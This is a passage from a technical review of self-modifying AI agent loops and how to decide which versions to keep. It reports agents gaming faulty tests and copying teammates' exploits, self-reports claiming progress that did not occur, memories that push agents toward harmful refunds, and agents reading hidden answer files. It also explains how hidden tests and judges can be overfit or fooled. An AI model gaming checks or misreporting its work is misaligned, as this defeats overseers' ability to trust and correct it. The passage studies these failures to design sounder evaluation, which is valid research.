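|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 7.5 | 10.1 | 18.3 |
| Equal numbers of proposals | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |
| Loss from peak to final score, equal proposals | 6.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With equal proposals, rollback on self-tests provided 6.2 points of SEAL's 7.7-point gain. The hidden audit added only 1.5 points, compared with about 8 in the main comparison. All three settings reached similar peaks, but the unprotected agents then overwrote their best programs. Rejecting many changes protects a good program even if the reasons are poor, so a useful further control would be a gate that rejects changes at random.

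SEAL's audit can also be wrong. In one run, SEAL accepted a program that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered true performance from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later proposals, leaving the agent with a worse program than the one it had replaced.

In three other games, SEAL improved the average in nine of 12 comparisons, tied in two and did slightly worse in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's Ms. Pac-Man score rose from 204 to 1,092. In Pong, two models still lost every point, because an acceptance rule can only preserve strategies the agent has already found.

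### A limit on any acceptance rule

Guo and colleagues also derive a limit on what a gate can achieve using only evidence the agent can see. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of rejecting a version that is no worse than the current one, and $\beta$ the chance of accepting one that is worse. $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the probability distributions of the visible evidence in these two cases. Then

$$\alpha+\beta\ \ge\ 1-\mathrm{TV}(P_+,P_-)$$

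TV is again the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P_+$ and $P_-$ assign to the same event. To prove the bound, suppose the gate accepts whenever the evidence falls in some set $E$. Then $\alpha = 1-P_+(E)$ and $\beta = P_-(E)$, so $\alpha+\beta = 1-(P_+(E)-P_-(E))$. The difference in parentheses can't exceed TV, so $\alpha+\beta$ is at least $1-\mathrm{TV}$.

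Suppose all Mender's tests pass for 95% of harmless changes and 90% of harmful ones, and the gate's decision depends only on whether they all passed. The total variation distance (TV) between the results for harmless and harmful changes is then 0.05, so the share of harmless changes rejected and the share of harmful ones accepted must add up to at least 95%. Accepting whatever passes would reject 5% of harmless changes and accept 90% of harmful ones. Rejecting everything would block all the harmful changes but also all the harmless ones. An outside check that passed 90% of harmless changes and 20% of harmful ones could lower the sum to 30%.

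How informative self-written tests are depends on how differently good and bad versions of the agent behave on them, which only an experiment can measure. The bound therefore doesn't show that such tests are always this uninformative. It also applies to outside checks, which help only if they separate good versions from bad ones.

### Loops that stagnate

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, measured both kinds of error in a different task. An agent edited a website to increase signups, and a simulator calculated how many visitors would sign up. The result depended on whether the page had a clear button, the size of the page, the number of steps and the length of the text. The agent could not reach the simulator. The experiment compared three ways of deciding which changes to keep, with three runs of six changes each:

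| Who decides | Changes accepted, out of 18 | Accepted changes that did not help | Average peak signups | Average final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 18 | 10 (56%) | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A separate, stronger model that reads the files | 9 | 4 (44%) | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 8 | 0 (by definition) | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent reported an improvement after every change, so relying on its reports meant accepting all its changes. In one run, its first three changes raised signups from 33 to 104. It then added customer quotes and an email form. These seemed sensible but made the page larger, and signups fell to 91.

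The separate judge accepted four of the ten changes that did not help and rejected three of the eight that did. Its two error rates add up to about 78%, somewhat better than the 100% expected from a judge with no information, but with only 18 changes, that advantage could be luck. It accepted a redesign that reduced signups by 23 and rejected two edits that would have added 15 and 16 signups. Its reasons were plausible, but it could not have predicted from the files how these particular visitors would react.

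The simulator's settings affect these figures. If customer quotes had attracted simulated visitors, many of the agent's later changes would have been improvements. Park and Choi claim only that a gap exists, not that it would be this large elsewhere. Their outside check is also narrow. Removing email verification added seven signups, and the study counts the judge's rejection of that change as an error. But the judge had a good reason to reject it, since it would let in unverified accounts.

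When the agent learned only whether the simulator had accepted a change, final signups averaged 110, compared with 113 when it also saw the numbers. As with SEAL, most of the benefit seems to come from the decision to accept or reject a change rather than from detailed feedback.

Park and Choi began this work after observing a real web service where an agent judged its own progress for six weeks. The agent accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while signups, payments and other outside measures stayed flat or at zero.

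### When success is visible

Park and Choi also gave the agent a task whose success anyone could check from the files. The page needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and 40 to 80 words of text. The same separate judge now accepted every change that met more of the requirements and rejected all the others, matching the outside check. The agent's own reports were still useless, and half the changes accepted because of them brought no improvement. A separate judge can therefore be enough when the work itself contains the evidence and the judge checks it.

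In *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent and its evaluator both revise their scaffolds without outside scores. The task requirements stay fixed, and the evaluator opens files and inspects the state of applications instead of relying on the agent's account. On a benchmark of office workflows, the pass rate was 22.3% for a single attempt and 37.0% with this method. Using the initial evaluator to pick the best of six ordinary attempts gave 31.2%, so more than half of the gain could come from having more attempts. A search guided by the benchmark's real scores reached 42.6%.

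A system can also combine self-written tests with an outside test that decides whether the work passes. In *CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), one model session writes instructions and scripts for a task, and another writes tests without seeing the first session's reasoning or code. Once the work passes these tests, a hidden test returns only "pass" or "fail", and a failure prompts the second session to write harder tests. *OpenSkill* (2026) isolates its test writer similarly. CoEvoSkills reached a pass rate of 71.1% on its benchmark, 40.5 percentage points above the same agent without these instructions. However, the system can run each set of instructions against the hidden test up to five times, so repeated attempts may explain part of the gain.

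*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division of labour for an agent that edits its model's weights. The agent tests each edit itself, but keeps it only if the benefit also appears on a set of reserved tasks. It once discarded an edit that had increased the number of tasks completed in its own small tests, because the reserved tasks did not show the same gain. It kept one edit in four sessions, which raised the share of household tasks completed from 41.6% to 45.2% on a separate test.

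## Whether gaming accumulates over generations

An exploit that passes the acceptance rule can do more harm in a self-modifying loop than in a single test, because later versions build on it. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an exploit written into an agent's design could spread. Every descendant inherits it, the versions that best exploit the evaluator's flaw survive in the greatest numbers, and after many generations nearly the whole population relies on that flaw.

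The argument needs both inheritance and selection. A new version of Mender inherits its parent's code. It may also inherit stored notes on what worked before, or see earlier high-scoring patches as examples. Any of these can carry an exploit, and selection then affects how fast it spreads. Suppose a share $x$ of the versions in one generation use an exploit that makes a version $w$ times as likely as an honest one to become a parent. If each generation replaces the last and children always inherit the exploit, the next generation's share $x'$ satisfies

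$$\frac{x'}{1-x'} = w\,\frac{x}{1-x}$$

An exploit that starts in 5% of versions spreads to 63% after five generations if $w=2$, but shrinks to less than 0.2% if $w=\tfrac12$. So gaming accumulates by selection only if it raises the score that selection uses.

The DGM's rule for choosing parents can strongly favour an exploit. A version whose exploit lifts its score from 30% to 60% becomes about six times as likely to be chosen as a parent. But each working child it produces lowers its chance of being chosen again, and versions without the exploit stay in the archive, so the exploit would spread more slowly than the sixfold advantage suggests.

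### Exploits that fill an archive

Such takeovers have happened in searches that evolve ordinary programs. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) examined 600 logged runs of three search methods. On a task that required scheduling 300 transactions, the highest-scoring program scheduled only three, but the scoring code gave it five times the best score from independent sampling. In the worst run, the top 69 distinct programs all used the same exploit, and over a third of all candidates had the exploit's score.

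That was the extreme case. The exploit filled the whole upper part of the archive in three of the task's 120 runs. With one of the search methods, the winning program placed every transaction in all 40 runs. An exploit can crowd out everything else once a search finds it, but many searches don't find one.

### Copying a teammate's exploit

Gaming can spread through examples, without selection. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions told agents not to write code for specific test inputs and to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent could pass the faulty test only by breaking these rules.

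Among agents working alone with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% gamed the test. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The record marked code that passed the visible tests as accepted and all other code as rejected. In the first round the record was empty, yet 33% of agents gamed the test. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone gamed the test, while 4 of 68 agents in teams did so without it.

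Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted exploit in the record, 94% gamed the test, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. That comparison probably overstates the effect of seeing an exploit, because teammates worked on the same problem and some problems are easier to game than others. A later experiment removed this bias by controlling how many accepted exploits the record contained.

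| Accepted exploits in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

One example still had a large effect on all three models. Claude Opus 5.5, however, never copied an exploit and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials.

Rejecting an exploit gave only limited protection. Most agents still copied an exploit marked as rejected in the record. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 exploits, and 34% of the agents that then saw them still gamed the test. Vaid suggests that an accepted exploit gives agents both permission and a working method, and that a rejection removes only the permission. The timing of warnings from honest teammates also mattered. After a warning, 20%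 of agents gamed the test if the exploit had no label, and 82% did if the record already marked it as accepted.

An archive of agent versions has some of the same features. A high score stored beside a version may work like an "accepted" label, and some loops give the editing model material from many versions. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) lists the Mendel Gödel Machine, which uses evidence from other lineages, and SelfSearch, which reuses records of earlier self-modifications. If the material given to the editing model includes a high-scoring exploit, the model may copy it into a new lineage.

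But Vaid's agents did not rewrite their own scaffolds, and no loop selected among them, so the experiments show imitation rather than evolution. The habit also passed poorly from one agent to another. When agents that had seen an accepted exploit got a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, they gamed it in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance. A new version of Mender is more like the fresh agent, because it inherits files but not its parent's conversation.

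How far gaming spread also depended on the problem. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always gamed the test. On one problem, the share of agents gaming the test rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. On another, none of 3,055 agents gamed it.

### When copied exploits die out

Honest work could never pass all the tests in Vaid's experiments. In most self-modifying loops it can, and honest successes then compete with exploits as examples. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, derived a condition for which of them wins. In their model, each agent sees $k$ passing submissions from the previous one before writing its own. Let $x$ be the small share of exploits among passing submissions. The chance that an agent sees one is then about $kx$.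 If $\theta_1$ is the probability that it responds with a passing exploit of its own, and $u_0$ is its success rate after seeing only honest work, the share of exploits is multiplied at each step by about

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}$$

Suppose Mender sees five earlier patches and, when one of them is an exploit, copies it 10% of the time. If Mender fixes 80% of bugs honestly, $\mathcal{R}$ is about 0.6 and the exploit fades. If Mender fixes only 25% honestly, $\mathcal{R}$ is 2 and the exploit's share doubles each generation while it is rare. In Vaid's experiments the honest fix rate $u_0$ was close to zero, which favours exploits as much as possible.

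Hu and colleagues tested whether gaming accumulates, starting with small models that had learned during training to tamper with a test program. Models without that training saw the tampering models' code as examples, then passed their own code down a chain. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the exploits. On tasks that a model solved honestly no more than half the time, exploits persisted in several chains after their original source was gone. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, one exploit became more common along the chain, and the comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive. As a self-modifying loop improves, the tasks it has yet to solve are the hard ones, so it may move towards the conditions in which exploits persisted.

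### Memories that reward shortcuts

An agent's memory can lead it to game a score even if each entry is accurate. Shao and colleagues gave models records of past actions and the ratings they had earned. In over 60% of cases, leading models then chose actions that had earned high ratings but harmed users or the business. Without the memories, they never did. When told to treat the memories only as references, models still chose such actions in 51.4% of cases on average, down from 71.8%.

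This kind of gaming can appear suddenly. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent's behaviour stayed stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. By round 60 it had begun to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings, and its safety had fallen sharply. The simulation tested only ten requests at a time, so the exact timing is uncertain.

*ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts this test and describes two ways a memory can mislead. Each of its 41 cases contains three successful and three failed interactions, followed by a new request. In the medical cases, reassurance earned high ratings and caution that proved unnecessary earned low ones. The worst outcomes of false reassurance are underrepresented because nobody sent feedback on them, which is a form of survivorship bias. In the customer-service cases, refunds always earned high ratings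 and following company policy earned low ones, so the memory reinforced the shortcut of giving refunds. Mender's memory could also leave out bad outcomes if it stored only patches that passed their tests. It would record the patch that turned unreadable dates into 1 January, but nothing from the users whose appointments moved.

Shi and colleagues also tested models before and after self-training on tasks the models had generated. After training, five of the six models followed the misleading memories more often, in up to 11 more of the 41 cases, and the sixth followed them in two fewer. When a separate model reviewed the training, one of the two worst-affected models resisted the memories in 30 cases instead of 14. However, self-training changes a model's weights, and the memories in the main test were handwritten and identical for every model. The results show that self-training can make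 a model easier to mislead, but not that memories get worse from one generation to the next.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) let agents keep their memory over ten games of the word puzzle Wordle, with the solution in a hidden file. Two of five models never read the file. The other three often needed several games to find it, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. This may be habit, or it may just be that the agents now knew where to look.

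### A lineage in which gaming declined

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* provides evidence from agents whose own code changed, and it points the other way. Its system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves a piece of code on a fixed budget. It sees only a public score and returns one solution. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's scaffold. The grade that decides whether to keep a rewrite is

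$$G(a)=\frac{s_1(a)+s_2(a)+\cdots+s_T(a)}{T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks, and $s_t(a)$ is the private-data score of the solution that research agent $a$ returns on task $t$. The tasks involve building machine-learning models, solving combinatorial problems and improving other agents' scaffolds. The loop runs each task several times, averages the scores, and keeps a rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far.

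A rewrite that only makes the agent better at exploiting the public score has no advantage under this rule. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the public score, so a loop that selected on that score would have kept them.

In an eight-day run, the loop accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The researchers then measured gaming on GPU kernels, which were not used in selection. As in the earlier workshop study from the same company, they compared each kernel's speed-up on its own with its speed-up in training. They used training programs for GPT-2 and two image models, which gave 38 kernel-program pairs. A pair counted as gaming if the kernel was more than 2% faster on its own but either crashed in training or kept less than half of its speed-up there.

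| Agent | Rate of gaming | Pairs out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% | 21 |
| Best agent after 47 steps | 39% | 15 |
| Final agent, from step 85 | 32% | 12 |
| Human-designed agent | 39% | 15 |

The fall from 21 pairs to 12 is about twice the standard error if the pairs are independent, but they probably aren't, because they share three training programs. The difference between the final agent and the human-designed one could easily be due to chance. An agent can also lower its rate by failing to speed up kernels, since a kernel counts only if it is faster alone. The decline across successive agents is compatible with the growth in gaming that Zhao and colleagues found within single searches.

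The researchers say they can't identify which rewrites caused the decline, but the final agent's code contains some candidates. Every prompt for writing code now includes a reminder that the score will depend on private data and that the model should prefer robust approaches. In Vaid's experiments, one sentence about acceptance was enough to produce a great deal of gaming, so one inherited sentence might also prevent some. The final agent also sees only a short summary of earlier attempts, whereas the starting agent saw all of them in full, including any high-scoring exploits it might copy. Adding each change separately to the starting agent would show how much each contributes.

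Another inherited change shows that the agents could influence the private grade to some extent. On one task, the private scoring script marked every test case as failed if any one of them failed. The final agent includes a patch that prevents this. The researchers describe the patch as a repair, and it seems to have been one, but an agent that can change how a private scoring script behaves might also be able to inflate its own score.

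### Explaining the contrast

Gaming most likely spread in some of these systems and declined in AIDE² because their grades differed in strength. In the program archives, exploits earned the highest scores, and in Vaid's teams the record listed them as accepted. In AIDE², an agent that returned an exploit would usually do badly on the private data, which makes $w$ less than 1. But if a flaw affects the public and private scores alike, selection still favours exploiting it.

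The systems also differ in what they pass on to later generations. A program archive passes on the exploiting program itself, and Vaid's agents saw an exploit for the problem they were working on. AIDE² passes on only the research agent's general procedure, and each new agent starts its tasks from the original code. As *What Improves, Who Drives It* notes, the agent that does the rewriting also stayed fixed during the main run, so it could not inherit a habit of gaming. In the DGM, by contrast, each parent edits its own code, and the audit described earlier found edits labelled as tampering that persisted through whole lineages.

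The base model strongly affects how much gaming occurs, but it is less likely to explain the decline. When Hu and colleagues showed models ten examples from their strongest source of exploits, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the exploit in 85% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. Claude Opus 4.7 also produced the rewrites for AIDE², so the decline there can't be simply due to using a model that doesn't tend to copy exploits. All the agents in the kernel comparison ran on the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, so the difference between them must come from the scaffold or chance.

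A direct test would be to run AIDE² several times from the same starting agent, selecting on the public score in half the runs and on the private score in the other half, and to measure gaming on the kernel tasks after every accepted rewrite. Both groups would have the same model and inherited material, so a consistent difference in gaming would come from the score used for selection.

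## Hidden tests and the limits on reusing them

A hidden test set consists of tasks the agent cannot see, and the agent learns its results on them only in part or not at all. AIDE² kept a rewrite only if it did better on private data, and SpecBench's hidden tests revealed that one "compiler" was only a lookup table. But each time hidden results are used to choose which version to keep, a little information about the hidden tasks passes into the code. After enough of these choices, a version can be fitted to those particular tasks even though nobody has leaked any of them.

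### How a hidden test loses its independence

Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, gives a minimal example. Suppose there are 100 possible tasks, and the hidden test is one of them, picked at random. A loop proposes 100 versions of an agent, each of which solves exactly one task, a different one every time. Every version therefore has a true success rate of 1%. The first has a 1% chance of passing. If the first 50 fail, the next has a 2% chance, because only 50 tasks are left, and if 99 fail, the last is certain to pass. The loop then accepts a version that fails 99% of tasks. Drawing a new hidden task for each version would keep the chance at 1%.

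*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows in a simulation how large the effect can become. An analyst has 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones. Each example has 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier can be expected to get more than 50% of new examples right. The analyst keeps the attributes that correlate with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combines the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy on the hidden set is over 63%. Each check reveals very little about the hidden examples, but the classifier combines the results of hundreds of checks. A loop could raise Mender's score on hidden bugs in the same way, by accumulating useless prompt edits that each happen to suit a few of them.

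Here the later candidates depend on how the earlier ones scored. This differs from the winner's curse, which appears even when all the candidates are fixed in advance.

### The cost of reuse

We can calculate how much reuse could mislead a loop in the worst case. Take an agent that somebody fixed before drawing the hidden tasks. If it attempts $n$ independent tasks, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, says that its score differs from its true success rate by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to a failure probability $\delta$ gives

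$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 200 tasks and $\delta$ = 0.05, the error is at most about 10 points.

Now suppose the loop has received $k$ answers, each either "accept" or "reject", and has learned nothing else about the hidden tasks. If we hold everything else fixed, including the loop's random choices, each sequence of answers leads to exactly one next agent. There are at most $2^k$ sequences, so in principle we could list every agent that might result before anyone draws the hidden tasks. The inequality applies to each agent on that list. The chance that at least one of them gets a misleading score is at most the sum of the separate chances, $2^k\times 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

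$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 200 tasks, the bound grows to 21 points after 20 answers and to 38 points after 80. Keeping it at 10 points through 20 answers would take about 950 tasks.

A loop that rarely accepts anything leaks less information, because most answers are the same. If Mender's loop must stop after five acceptances, 80 answers can produce about 26 million histories instead of $2^{80}$, and the bound falls from 38 points to 23.

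Numerical scores reveal more. A score on 200 tasks can take 201 values, so 20 scores allow $201^{20}$ possible sequences, and the bound rises to 52 points. Some loops reveal more than a score. After each round, *VERSE* (2026), a method for evolving scaffolds, gives its optimiser the accuracy on 50 validation tasks and a list of which ones the latest edit fixed or broke. The optimiser does not receive the tasks, but it can learn which edits work on them. The final results come from separate test tasks, so this feedback cannot directly inflate them.

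*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that exploits the numerical scores on competition leaderboards. An entrant submits random yes-or-no answers many times, keeps the submissions that scored above 50%, and takes their majority vote on each answer. Each kept submission matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. After $k$ submissions, the vote's score on $n$ hidden labels exceeds 50% by an amount of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, while its accuracy on any other labels stays at 50%.

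### Why ordinary searches overfit less

The bound is a guarantee for the worst case, in which a search uses every answer to fit the hidden tasks as closely as possible. Most searches don't do this, so the bound doesn't predict typical results.

In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), Sun, Zeng and colleagues had a small language model improve a program that classifies forest types. The model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and the loop reused the same 2,000 examples throughout. When the loop always took the best-scoring change, the final score overstated the improvement by 0.4 points. The worst-case bound on this overstatement would have been 33 points even if the model had learned only which change won each round. Individual decisions were much less reliable, as 75 of about 390 accepted changes brought no improvement on separate data.

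One explanation for the small overall error is that successful changes are simple. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let research agents build models for eight machine-learning tasks, then summarised each winning strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh agent with only the summary and the training data largely reproduced the original performance. A summary that short cannot carry much information about particular validation examples. When the researchers instead gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, 38 of 102 saved models did over 10% better on validation data than on held-out data. This gap disappeared when fresh agents worked from summaries.

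In the same study, agents that learned only whether each model beat the best so far did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. Revealing the audit scores in SEAL brought no visible benefit either. Designers can therefore often withhold scores without much loss in performance.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for leaderboards that entrants can query many times. It has a margin $\eta$, and handles each submission as follows:

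1. Compute the submission's score on the hidden set.
2. If the score beats the displayed best by more than $\eta$, round it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and display it.
3. Otherwise, display the old best score again.

A displayed score between 0 and 1 can rise by $\eta$ only about $1/\eta$ times. The whole history therefore consists of a few rises and the times at which they happened, however many submissions there are. Blum and Hardt proved that with a suitable margin, the displayed score is very likely to stay within an error of order

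$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

of the best true score among the $k$ submissions so far. They also proved that no method can guarantee an error smaller than order $\sqrt{\ln(k)/n}$.

The guarantee requires a large hidden set, but the number of submissions matters little. With 10,000 tasks and the best choice of margin, the full formula gives an error of about 15 points after 80 submissions and 19 after a million. With 200 tasks, the error after 80 submissions is over 50 points, so the guarantee is useless for a test like Mender's.

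A practical version of the Ladder automatically sets the margin to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the best one. If two versions of Mender get different results on 20% of 200 tasks, the margin is about 3 points. This version has no formal proof, but it withstood the voting attack on 4,000 hidden labels, which strongly inflated ordinary scores. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, it produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own leaderboard. That competition had shown little overfitting, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder didn't distort the ranking.

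The guarantee assumes that the hidden tasks are independent samples of the work that matters. Running a separate Ladder for each entrant also assumes that nobody uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Parallel runs of Mender that share their findings would be like one entrant with several accounts. The Ladder gives a reliable score only for the best version so far, whereas the DGM uses the scores of all archived versions to choose parents.

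### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, uses an open set of tasks as well as a hidden one. The agent can study the open set freely. The designers choose a threshold $T$ and a budget $B$, and the program answers each question about a version's score like this:

1. Compute the version's average score on both sets.
2. If the two differ by less than $T$ plus some random noise, return the score on the open set.
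3. Otherwise, return the score on the hidden set plus fresh noise, and reduce the budget by one.
4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

Suppose $T$ is 4 points. If Mender scores 55% on the open set and 53% on the hidden set, the answer will probably be 55%, which reveals only that the hidden score is close. If the hidden score is 45%, the answer will be roughly 45%. Because of the noise, changing one hidden task would barely change the probability of any answer, a property called differential privacy. The answers therefore reveal little about individual tasks, so a search cannot use them to fit those tasks closely.

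The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\beta$, every answer is within $\tau$ of the true score as long as fewer than $B$ questions have involved an open-set score that was wrong by more than $\tau/2$. For $m$ questions in total, the hidden set needs a size of order

$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\times\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\ln\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau}}\right\}$$

Here too, the hidden tasks must be independent samples. The total number of questions matters only through its logarithm, so confirming accurate open scores uses little of the budget, while misleading scores use it up.

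This formula leaves out very large constants. For 80 questions, a budget of five, an error of 10 points and 95% confidence, the proof requires nearly seven million hidden tasks. Dwork and colleagues say the values in the proof are not meant for direct use. In their simulation with random labels, a threshold of 4 points and much less noise than the proof uses were enough to prevent the false 63%. When they made 20 attributes informative, the same method still found a good classifier.

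Small samples would be a problem for a coding loop. With 60 open tasks and 200 hidden ones, chance alone would make Mender's two scores differ by more than 4 points over half the time. The budget would soon run out, especially if the loop checked only versions with unusually high open scores.

### Selection contracts for a whole run

Lu focuses on the decision to accept a new version of an agent. Lu's "selection contract" is a set of conditions under which a higher score is good evidence of a real improvement.

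It starts with an error budget. Suppose a run makes at most $M$ decisions and, whatever happened earlier, decision $i$ has a probability of at most $\delta_i$ of accepting a version that falls short of the required improvement. The chance of any such mistake in the whole run is then at most $\delta_1+\dots+\delta_M$. Rejected proposals use up the budget too, since each was a chance to make a mistake. If Mender's designers allow a 5% risk over 80 decisions and divide it equally, each decision can have a risk of at most 0.0625%.

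To keep each risk that low, Lu's rule tests the candidate and the current version on the same $m$ fresh tasks. The designers fix the candidate and the number of tasks beforehand, so they cannot keep adding tasks until the candidate passes. If $\bar Y$ is the candidate's average lead, the loop accepts it only when

$$\bar Y>\tau+b+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta_i)}{m}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the smallest improvement worth having, and $b$ allows for the difference between the test and real use. With $\tau$ and $b$ both zero, Mender would need a 27-point lead on 200 fresh tasks. A 5-point lead would be enough only with about 5,900 fresh tasks per decision. The rule is cautious because it allows for the greatest possible variation in results. If the two versions get different results on only 20% of tasks, a test that accounts for this would need roughly 800 tasks.

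No amount of testing can determine $b$. In Lu's example, a test shows the greatest possible gain on every task when the real effect is the greatest possible loss. If the designers assume that $b$ is zero, more tasks only make them more confident in a false conclusion. They need outside evidence, such as a comparison between Mender's test results and maintainers' decisions on the same patches. If they cannot rule out a very large difference, the rule accepts nothing.

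Lu points out that a hidden audit reused across proposals, as in SEAL, needs a separate argument for its validity. Sun and colleagues provide one for their method, REUSE, by dividing the error budget among all possible histories of decisions, since the agent learns only those decisions. In their experiment with 2,000 examples, REUSE accepted roughly 100 changes, none of them falsely, and the final improvement matched that of always taking the highest-scoring candidate. Dividing the budget evenly among all possible comparisons also prevented false acceptances, but the improvement was only 2.4 points, compared with 7.0 for REUSE. REUSE probably did better because it allows more risk in early rounds, when large gains are still available.

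With 200 tasks, REUSE would soon become very strict. Suppose Mender's loop tests one candidate per round, and each candidate's results differ from the current version's on 40 tasks. If the total risk is 5% and half of it is reserved for estimating the size of the gains, a candidate must win 29 of those 40 tasks to be accepted in the first round. By round 21, after three acceptances, a candidate must win 38.

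*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) accepts some mistakes in return for more progress. Its rule, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted updates that reduce performance by more than a chosen amount. Compared with accepting any update that scores higher, TRUST reduced the average share of accepted updates that were inferior from 45.6% to 2.8% across three benchmarks and two models. The guarantee depends on an assumed limit on how much reuse can inflate a bad candidate's results, and setting that limit too low would undermine it.

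### Replacing the tasks

Designers can also restore independence by replacing the hidden tasks. The rows below show the gain, calculated by counting histories. Each row is for 20 versions of Mender tested in turn, and the bound covers all 20 scores with 95% confidence.

| Hidden tasks needed in total | How the loop uses them | Runs per version | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | The same 200 for every version | 200 | 21 points |
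| 1,000 | 50 new tasks for every version | 50 | 26 points |
| 1,000 | 200 new tasks after every fourth version | 200 | 14 points |
| 1,000 | All 1,000 for every version | 1,000 | 9 points |
| 4,000 | 200 new tasks for every version | 200 | 13 points |

Replacing the tasks after every fourth version works almost as well as replacing them after every version, and needs a quarter as many tasks. If tasks are scarce but runs take little compute, reusing all 1,000 tasks works better than splitting them into small fresh batches.

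Good tasks are often scarce. *VERSE* drew its training and validation tasks from a pool of 593 that SWE-rebench, a benchmark of real software issues, had released over 14 months. At that rate, about 42 a month, 200 new tasks would take nearly five months. Designers could write their own, but they would have to check that each task is solvable and that its tests are sound.

New tasks may also be harder or easier than the old ones, so scores from different batches are hard to compare. The loop therefore has to run the current version again on every new batch. At the DGM's price of nearly $6 per task, testing both versions on 200 tasks costs about $2,300 per decision, twice as much as testing the candidate alone. Designers can move retired tasks to the open set, where the agent can learn from its failures.

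### Weak and narrow hidden tests

The guarantees for reused tests concern the gap between a score on the hidden tasks and the average score on all tasks of that kind, marked the same way. If the marking accepts silenced crashes, adding hidden tasks only gives a more precise measure of how well Mender silences crashes.

Secrecy can also make such faults harder to find, because fewer people can inspect the tests and report mistakes. SpecBench's hidden tests were useful because they combined features. Secret tests of one feature at a time would probably have missed the failures these tests found.

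A hidden test set can be as narrow as an open one. For example, a hidden set of ordinary programming exercises would not have revealed AFlow's loss of refusals.

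## Evaluators that are updated along with the agent

New hidden tasks can't repair a flaw in the marking. If a language model judges Mender's patches and the search has found a kind of bad patch that the judge accepts, the designers have to change the judge.

A fixed evaluator can also stop distinguishing between versions of an agent. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) evolved an agent that writes scientific papers and scored it with an AI reviewer. When they kept the reviewer fixed, it eventually accepted all 75 of the agent's validation papers, so a better paper could no longer earn a higher score.

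### How an agent and its evaluator can drift

An evaluator that changes along with the agent can stop measuring progress toward the goal. Suppose the loop selects versions of Mender that a reviewer scores highly, and selects reviewers that score the newest version's patches highest. Mender could end up writing long patches with confident comments, and the reviewers could end up rewarding them. Both would score higher without Mender fixing any more bugs.

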